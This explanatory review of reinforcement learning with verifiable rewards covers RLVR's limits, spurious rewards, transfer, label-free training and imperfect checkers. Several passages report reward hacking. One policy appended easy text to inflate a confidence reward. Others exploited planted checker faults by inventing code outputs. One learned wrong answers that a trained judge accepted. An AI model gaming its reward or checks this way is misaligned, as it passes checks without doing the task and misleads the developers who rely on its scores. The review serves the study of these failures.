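| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checkers and reward models | 79.8 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training with checkers alone produced almost all of the AIME score. It helped far less with general requests, where the largest late improvement came with the reward models. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its models judged using the ArenaHard prompt format, so some of this improvement may come from the policy learning what this type of judge rates highly. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

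Slow checks also limited R1. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than the company's previous model.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write formal proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning, with Lean as the checker. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A second system solved a geometry problem, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal. A language model had translated a large collection of maths problems from ordinary language into Lean for training, but people had written the originals, and people translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

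Newer models have since scored much higher in both maths and coding, but their scores are weaker evidence about RLVR. Developers usually also change the pretraining data, model size, example answers and computing time per question, and a finished model's score doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of RLVR. To measure what RLVR contributes, researchers have to compare a model just before and just after it.

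### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Training may have raised R1-Zero's AIME score mostly by making correct answers more frequent on problems the base model could already solve occasionally, rather than by adding new ability. To test for this, researchers let the model attempt each problem k times and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will nearly always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

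Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR in this way. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one of their runs, in which they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

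| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt (%) | Training problems, 256 attempts (%) | Test problems, 1 attempt (%) | Test problems, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The policy became much more reliable, but the set of problems it could solve at all got slightly smaller. After step 150, it improved far more on the training problems than on the test problems.

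Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, in a Llama model, and in coding and visual maths. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a batch of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one its starting model had missed.

Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' correct answers. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. Guessing can't explain the coding results either, since a program rarely passes a full test suite by accident. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, did extend what it could solve, even when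 it was allowed many attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding reasoning it already had, but does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They allow that more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change this. Their runs were also short compared with DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. The 450 steps in the table produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's training, and used a much smaller model.

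Even if they are right, greater reliability is very useful. A user with 256 candidate answers and no answer key usually doesn't know which to believe. Developers have the key during training, and RLVR uses it to train the model to give the right answer first. Losing rare solutions matters more when the user also has a checker, such as a programmer who has tests and can run many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point and recommends that researchers report the problems a model could solve before training but not after, because a higher average can hide them.

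Several replies argue that RLVR can do more than sharpen. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, both among problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. The total didn't show this gain because the model also became unable to solve more and more other problems as training went on. Part of the gain may be chance, since a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. But the study also trained a model only on problems where it had initially failed all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

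*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction between sharpening old skills and gaining new ones, arguing that the first is one way to achieve the second. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem on about 8% of attempts, even though it has learned no new steps.

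A third reply addresses the weakness of GRPO described earlier, that a model learns nothing from a question when no answer in the group is correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) first finds problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

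Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the matter. The work on problem difficulty found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changes models' outputs but not how they represent their own arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since they concern different parts of the model.

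The evidence suggests that, in short runs on small open models, RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and the model's answers somewhat less varied. Nothing in the method makes this a fixed limit, and developers can go beyond it by training on harder problems that the model still sometimes solves. They have less to train on when the base model never produces a correct answer.

### Gains from random rewards

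Two months after the paper by Yue and colleagues, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The researchers then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
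|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 29.1 |
| 1 for matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 for matching a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| 1 at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| 1 for any answer in a box | 13.8 |

If random numbers produce most of the gain, then a gain on this benchmark doesn't show that the model learned anything from the checker. But the result didn't carry over to most other models. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even for Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

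Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the way Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more. The increase in code can't explain the whole effect, because if accuracy within each group had stayed the same, even a model that always wrote code would have gained only 11.5 points, reaching 60.9%.

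In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards can favour a habit. Without clipping, random rewards push every word's probability up as often as down, and the pushes cancel out on average. With a 20% limit, a word that had a 2% chance gets no further upward push once it passes 2.4%. For a word that had a 90% chance, the limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore cuts short the upward pushes for rare words but not for common ones, and the policy drifts towards what it already tended to do. If that habit happens to give good answers, accuracy rises.

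Other researchers suspect that the benchmark leaked into the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and attributed them to memorised problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), in its review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a benchmark that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with a study of the model's layers and describes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers.

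But memorisation doesn't explain everything either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two types of logic task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied datasets not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's training sources, and argues that updates from random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The review also describes an argument that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that the model's initial strength matters instead. It treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

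Another possibility is that researchers measured the starting models badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised *Spurious Rewards* and other papers on these grounds, and argued that reinforcement learning should at least beat simply putting a few worked examples in the model's prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the team behind *Spurious Rewards*, reports that one irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did.

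These results don't make answer keys unnecessary. Correct rewards did best on MATH-500, and their advantage was clearest on new questions and other model families, which are better tests of whether a model has learned something. Tests of a new training method therefore need a control run with random rewards and results from more than one kind of model. A later section covers whether a model's own majority answer can replace the key.

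### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

Transfer matters a great deal to the claim that AI feedback can replace human labels, because if training a model on maths problems with checkable answers also improved its legal memos and essays, developers could do without labels for many tasks that have no checker.

There is good evidence that training on one reasoning task can improve performance on others, but the effect is patchy. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had learned maths by reinforcement learning with models that had learned it by imitating worked solutions. The models trained by reinforcement learning did much better on tasks outside maths, where the other models had often got worse. In the *REASONING GYM* experiments, training on games improved results on algebra by 21.8% and on a category of cognitive puzzles by 13.1%, even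 though the models remained poor at the games. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding.

The reasoning strategies a model practises seem to matter more than how closely its training tasks resemble the new ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compared strategies and found that some carry over to unfamiliar tasks and others don't. In that study, changing the training problems so that each input matched exactly one output improved performance on unfamiliar problems with several solutions, even though the changed training problems resembled those problems less than the original ones did.

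However, some reported transfer is only a change of format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models that improved on general multiple-choice tests after learning maths by RLVR. On one physics question, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ended with the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a scoring program that read only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from that benchmark, this program measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a program that could read either format measured a gain of 9.8.

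Lyu repeated the comparison for four pairs of models and three benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with the usual scoring programs and 4.0 with the fairer one. Having language models read the answers independently gave a similar result, with 77% of the gain due to format, compared with 82% under the fairer program. A larger pair of models, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, showed almost no such effect. So the real transfer in the small models was positive but modest, and published figures may exaggerate it where the scoring program is built for a format the models learned in training.

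The same caution applies to other large gains. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, with a separate checking program for each theorem. The MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after RLVR. The paper attributes the improvement to transfer, since the training data contained no problems from the benchmark and did not teach its answer format. But 13% is a very low starting point, which raises the objection of Chandak and colleagues. Most of the gain also came before the reinforcement learning.

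Training with a checker can also improve a model's performance on new tasks more than training with an AI judge. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) trained copies of one model on visual reasoning tasks, with either a checker or a vision-language model supplying the reward. On tasks neither copy had practised, the checker-trained copy scored 0.377 and the judge-trained copy 0.345, compared with 0.328 for training on examples. The judge-trained copy soon stopped improving, while the checker-trained copy kept improving.

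All these tests still have definite answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also tested open-ended conversation, which doesn't, and varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. A policy trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model supplying the score, improved at maths and code almost as much as a policy trained on maths with a checker. Training with a checker produced limited gains in open-ended conversation, and these levelled off whatever prompts the policy was trained on. Larger gains there required a reward model, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended.

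The runs were small, at 20 to 27 hours on a graphics processor, and the models answered without extended reasoning, so longer training could produce different results. But DeepSeek's much larger project had similar results. R1-Zero was excellent at competition maths and mediocre on general requests. The large improvements on general requests came when DeepSeek added readable examples and, later, rewards based on preferences. The round of reinforcement learning with checkers between those two stages made little difference.

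## Can a model train with no answer key at all?

Answer keys get harder to produce as models attempt problems that few people can solve, so researchers have tried to do without them. Some reward the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer or for being confident. Others let the policy invent tasks and have a program work out the correct answers. Only the second approach adds information from outside the model, which makes a large difference in long runs, though some papers call both "unsupervised".

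### The majority vote as a label

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a test's questions without the answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 answers, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Half of the 64 then go through the usual RLVR update, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. If the most common answer to the primes question is 77, which is correct, the rewards are the same as with a real answer key.

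The table shows scores before and after this training. AMC is another school maths competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
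| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The first row is weak evidence for voting because random rewards also helped that model a lot. Random rewards did little for Llama models, so Llama's 15.1 points on MATH-500 are stronger evidence.

Training can make a model more accurate than its original vote. After a small Qwen model trained on AMC, its single answers beat its original 16-answer vote by more than 20 points. The labels come from the current policy, so they can improve as it improves.

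### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five samples is right with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is right if at least three samples are:

P(vote right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority vote over five samples is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 64 samples is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, more samples make the vote less accurate, falling from 32% with five samples to about 5% with 64.

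Training then moves p itself. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the average push on the policy's preference for the right answer when three samples vote:

push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Training raises p when it is above one half and lowers it when it is below, so the policy becomes more likely to give whichever answer it already favours. Accuracy therefore improves on questions the model usually gets right and worsens on those it usually gets wrong.

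Most maths questions have many possible wrong answers, which can help majority voting because the correct answer only has to be more common than any single mistake. Suppose the policy is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly among six wrong answers, 10% each. With five samples and ties broken at random, the vote is right about 60% of the time, compared with 32% if every mistake were the same wrong answer. With 64 samples, it is almost always right.

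Mistakes often aren't spread evenly, though. If many samples leave out 2 when listing the primes, 75 may be more common than 77, and taking more samples will then make the vote more likely to give the wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this is especially likely on complex tasks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how rewarding a popular wrong answer gives it more votes from round to round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool to break the cycle.

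Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the labels Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose by vote on AIME 2024 were right at the start, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's answers were so scattered that even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. The researchers call this a "lucky hit" and offer it as one reason the method works on hard questions.

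The 92% makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose two of eight answers to the primes question are 75, one is the correct answer, 77, and the other five are all different. The majority vote picks 75, and five of the eight rewards are still correct because they mark wrong answers as wrong. But GRPO gives both answers of 75 an advantage of +1.73, as much as two correct answers would have received, and makes the other six less likely, including 77. Training therefore reinforces only a wrong answer, even though most of the rewards are correct.

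### Confidence as the reward

A vote needs short answers that a program can compare. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement with Intuitor, a method that rewards the model's confidence. At each word, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from all being equal, then average this over the answer. After "2 + 3 + 5 =", a model that puts nearly all its probability on "10" scores higher than one that spreads it over several numbers.

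One study trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with three different rewards. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting a program's output.

| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
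| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly worse than using the answer key on maths and clearly better on code, which none of these runs had practised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole text, not just the final answer, helps. Part of the benefit may come from learning to write coherently, which requires no new maths. A smaller Qwen model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense before training and coherently afterwards.

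The policy also learned to exploit the reward in one variant, where a frozen copy of the starting model measured the confidence. After about 100 steps, the policy began appending an already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict, so the reward went up while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current policy supplied the confidence scores, at least in runs of this length.

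### What happens in long runs

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *TTRL*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, voted labels worked at least as well as true answers. Later, the model's answers increasingly agreed with the vote while accuracy fell. The researchers tuned four settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

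The methods failed in different ways. Models trained with voting or Intuitor's confidence measure declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also found that every method tested eventually collapsed. All of them made Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest reasoner tested, worse from the start.

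Experiments on single questions support the idea that this training mainly strengthens existing preferences. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

Training on 32 or 128 questions was stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more the policy learned to raise the reward without getting more answers right. This may be why *TTRL* did so well on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

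Ding attributes the effect to the parameters that all questions share. Suppose the policy has a slight general tendency to answer 0. Every question can strengthen this tendency, but training directly adjusts the policy's preference on a particular question only when that question comes up. With more questions, the policy takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the general tendency has more time to grow. In the extreme case, the policy gives the same answer to every question, making the vote unanimous and the reward perfect. Ding's evidence comes from simulations and a small network, in which removing the shared tendency prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. Nobody has yet shown that the same mechanism explains the failures of full-sized language models.

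Wrong labels are a large part of the problem. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the true answers to find every question whose voted label was wrong, and training stayed stable once those questions were kept out of the update. One remedy that needs no answer key, from *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to reward an answer only when the vote is strongly one-sided. This removes labels with weak agreement, but not wrong labels that most of the votes support. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account of when voted labels are reliable.

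But a model can also improve with labels that are nearly all wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the starting model's majority answer was usually wrong, then trained the model using its majority votes as labels. It settled on its wrong answers to those questions, yet it improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. Correct labels can't explain that improvement, which resembles the gains from random rewards.

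Across seven models, those that trained longer on voted labels before collapsing also tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR, so a short run without an answer key can help developers choose which model to train.

### A program that computes the answers

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also gave their models no questions or answers written by people, but they took the reward from a program. For example, the policy might write a Python function that adds up the primes below n and propose the input 20. Python runs the function and stores the result, 77, as the answer. The policy then tries to predict that output from the code and the input. If the policy misread its own code on most attempts, a majority vote over its answers would make the misreading the label, while Python would still return 77.

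There are two other types of task. In one, the policy gets the function and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. More than one input can be correct (20, 21, 22 and 23 all give 77 here), so the checker runs the function on the proposed input and checks that it gives the required output. In the other, the policy gets some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the function, which the checker tests on examples the policy wasn't given.

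The same model proposes and solves the tasks, and it receives a reward for both. For a proposal, the reward depends on how often the policy can solve it:

proposal reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the policy always or never succeeds

A task that the policy solves on two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The reward favours tasks that are hard but possible. Before using a task, the system checks that the code runs, doesn't use certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

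The training began with a single example, a function that returns its input. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on maths benchmarks, although this training used only code. Larger models gained more on the combined average, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

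Zhao, Wu and colleagues report that their best 7B Absolute Zero model had a combined average of 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best earlier model trained on human-curated questions. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen. Starting from the same version as the earlier model, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8%, while the earlier model, trained on 57,000 curated questions, reached 48.6%. So training on self-proposed tasks came close to training on a large human collection, but the results don't clearly show that it can replace it.

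As with R1-Zero, "zero data" describes only this stage of training. People also chose the three task types and wrote the rules for accepting tasks. The method works only where a program can compute the answers.

He et al. tested a reward that falls between self-generated labels and checks by an outside program. The policy tried to combine numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value, then judged its own expression, which is much easier than finding one. Training on these verdicts worked far better than rewarding low uncertainty. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered. The researchers call this an external reward, but the verdicts still come from the policy's own parameters, so it is closer to an AI judge with an easy task than to a check run in Python.

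### Spending a few true labels well

Developers can train a model with true answers for only some of the questions. Wang and colleagues limited true answers to 20% of the questions in each batch and used two small classifiers to select those questions. The classifiers use signals available after the policy has written its answers, such as how the votes divide, how long the answers are and the model's internal activity.

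The first classifier estimates whether the voted label is right. Questions whose voted label looks reliable keep it, with a smaller update if there is some doubt. For the remaining questions, a second classifier estimates how much a true label would change the update. The questions with the highest estimates get true labels, and training skips the rest.

To measure the change, the researchers compute the advantages of all the answers twice, with the voted label and with the true one, and take the distance between the two lists:

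gap = √(sum of squared differences in advantage)

If the vote is right, the gap is 0. If three of eight answers to the primes question give 75, two give the correct 77, and the others are all different, the gap is about 4.8. If none of the eight gives 77, the gap is only about 2.8, because every advantage is 0 with the true label. A true label helps most when the right answer is among the samples but loses the vote. When no answer is right, dropping the question prevents the same harm without needing a label.

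The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true labels chosen by the classifiers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

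True labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the other questions still harmed training. With the classifiers, labelling the same share of questions kept training stable and closed 55% to 88% of the gap between using votes and labelling every question. For the 1.7B model, labelling 40% of the questions matched labelling all of them.

The saving may be smaller in practice. Training went through the data twice and could select different questions each time, so it may have needed answers to more than a fifth of the questions. The true labels also came from an existing dataset, where every answer is equally easy to look up. If people had to produce them, the selected questions could well be expensive to label, because the policy tends to get them wrong and some would be hard for people too.

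## What happens when the check is wrong?

That last experiment treated its dataset's labels as true, but answer keys and checkers can be wrong. A checker or judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. How often these errors happen usually matters less than whether the policy can learn to produce the wrong outputs that pass.

### Random errors

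Let a be the probability that a checker passes a right answer, and b the probability that it passes a wrong one. If a pass earns a reward of 1, right answers earn a on average and wrong answers earn b, so

average reward gap = a − b

Suppose a task is so hard that only 5% of the policy's answers are right, and the checker passes 95% of right answers (a = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05). Of 1,000 answers, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. On average the checker passes 47.5 of the right ones and 47.5 of the wrong ones, so half of all rewards go to wrong answers.

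Training can still work because right answers earn 0.90 more reward on average than wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.095, so the average right answer is 0.855 above the mean and the average wrong answer is 0.045 below it. GRPO therefore makes right answers more likely overall, even though it also reinforces some wrong ones. The errors matter less as the policy improves. Once half of its answers are right, the same checker gives only 5% of the rewards to wrong answers.

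Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed how this gap affects GRPO when the errors are random. If a exceeds b, the share of right answers keeps rising. If the two are equal, training pushes the policy neither way, and if b is larger, the policy gets steadily worse. In their model, a smaller positive gap slows learning but doesn't change the final result. They trained a small Qwen model to write Python with different error rates, and the results switched from improvement to decline at a gap of zero, as predicted.

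False acceptances did more harm than false rejections, though. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the model in these runs scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. On the hard task above, a checker with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 has the same gap as one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. But the second checker's rewards vary more, so after the division its right answers score 0.62 higher than wrong ones on average, compared with 0.94 for the first.

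Some models can still learn well when many rewards are randomly wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the review covers, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, only about four points less than with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though the formula gives a gap of 0.4 there and predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

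The harm also depends on where the errors fall. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems while flipping some of the test results. When they flipped all the results for up to 20% of answer groups, the average score stayed within one point of the error-free score, and at 30% it stayed within about two. Because they used 90 validation problems and only a few runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be almost three points. Flipping the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

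If the check flips every grade in a group, all of the group's advantages are reversed. If this happens to 20% of groups, the other 80% outweigh them and the average update keeps 60% of its strength. A single flipped grade can do damage where there would otherwise be no update. If all eight answers to a question are wrong but the check passes one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than the correct answers got in the primes example.

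### Errors the policy can learn to produce

Now suppose the checker on the hard task always rejects 902 of the 950 wrong answers and always accepts the other 48 because they share a feature that it mishandles. Its error rates are almost the same as before, but each of the 48 now earns a reward of 1, slightly more than the 0.95 that right answers earn on average.

Training makes both the right answers and these wrong ones more common, and the reward does not move the policy from the wrong ones to the right ones. The false acceptance rate, b, also rises. It is 0.5 when half of the policy's wrong answers have the feature and 1 when all of them do, at which point the gap is negative. A developer who measured the checker only before training would have seen a reassuring 0.05 in both cases.

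Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Their models practised adding and subtracting decimals, where the true answer is always available. The table shows the results for OLMo3-7B, which reached 85.6% with the perfect checker.

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections | Slower, usually with a similar final score |
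| Fails right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Fails every right answer written in English | Much slower |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stalls below the score with a perfect checker |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% |

The policy could still improve despite the systematic false rejections because it could learn to avoid them. The checker that rejected answers in English started with a false rejection rate of nearly 100%, but a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. If a checker rejects every answer to a category of questions, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing about that category.

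Most of the false acceptances stalled training. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

The two planted words had different effects because of the habits that went with them. Answers that began with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, so rewarding the word did limited harm. When it used "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measured such habits by averaging the true advantage of all answers that contained a given phrase. Phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start of training, but tended to disappear if they were rare.

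Reducing errors didn't always help. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Real test suites also make systematic errors, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time, but the policy doesn't always exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied existing faults, rather than planted ones, in a widely used set of Python problems. The tests accept 15.3% of the base model's programs that a stricter suite rejects, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. The faults raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged, and the false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps.

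### How often answer checkers are wrong

Even a seemingly simple check, such as comparing a maths answer with a key, can fail right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based programs that do this. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these agreed closely with human verdicts. More than 99% of the answers the programs passed were right, but the programs failed 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on one difficult dataset. These included answers in different units from the key, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. On general science questions, the programs failed more than 40% of right answers.

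False rejections also became more common as the models that wrote the answers got stronger, because strong models solve more problems with complicated answers. A checker's settings also affect how often it rejects correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, although all were mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

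An AI judge that sees the key can recognise more of these variants, but it also accepts some wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with an AI judge on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. The checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances. The judge made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances, so about half of its verdicts were wrong. Its gap, a − b, was therefore below 0.04, hardly better than a coin toss, however many of the 500 answers were actually right.

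Huang and colleagues kept the rule-based checker and added a small but better judge to review only the answers the checker had rejected. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone and 41.0% before training. *TinyV* (2025) used a similar design and, according to the review, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per training step. Such judges matter most where answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the choice of checker made little difference on competition problems with numerical answers but was very important when answers were harder to verify.

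Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their judge by training it to check answers. It became more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but the policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same outputs fell, because the policy had learned to produce wrong outputs that the judge accepted. The researchers found similar weaknesses when they probed the untrained judge directly, so it may have worked in training only because the policy trained with it never exploited them.

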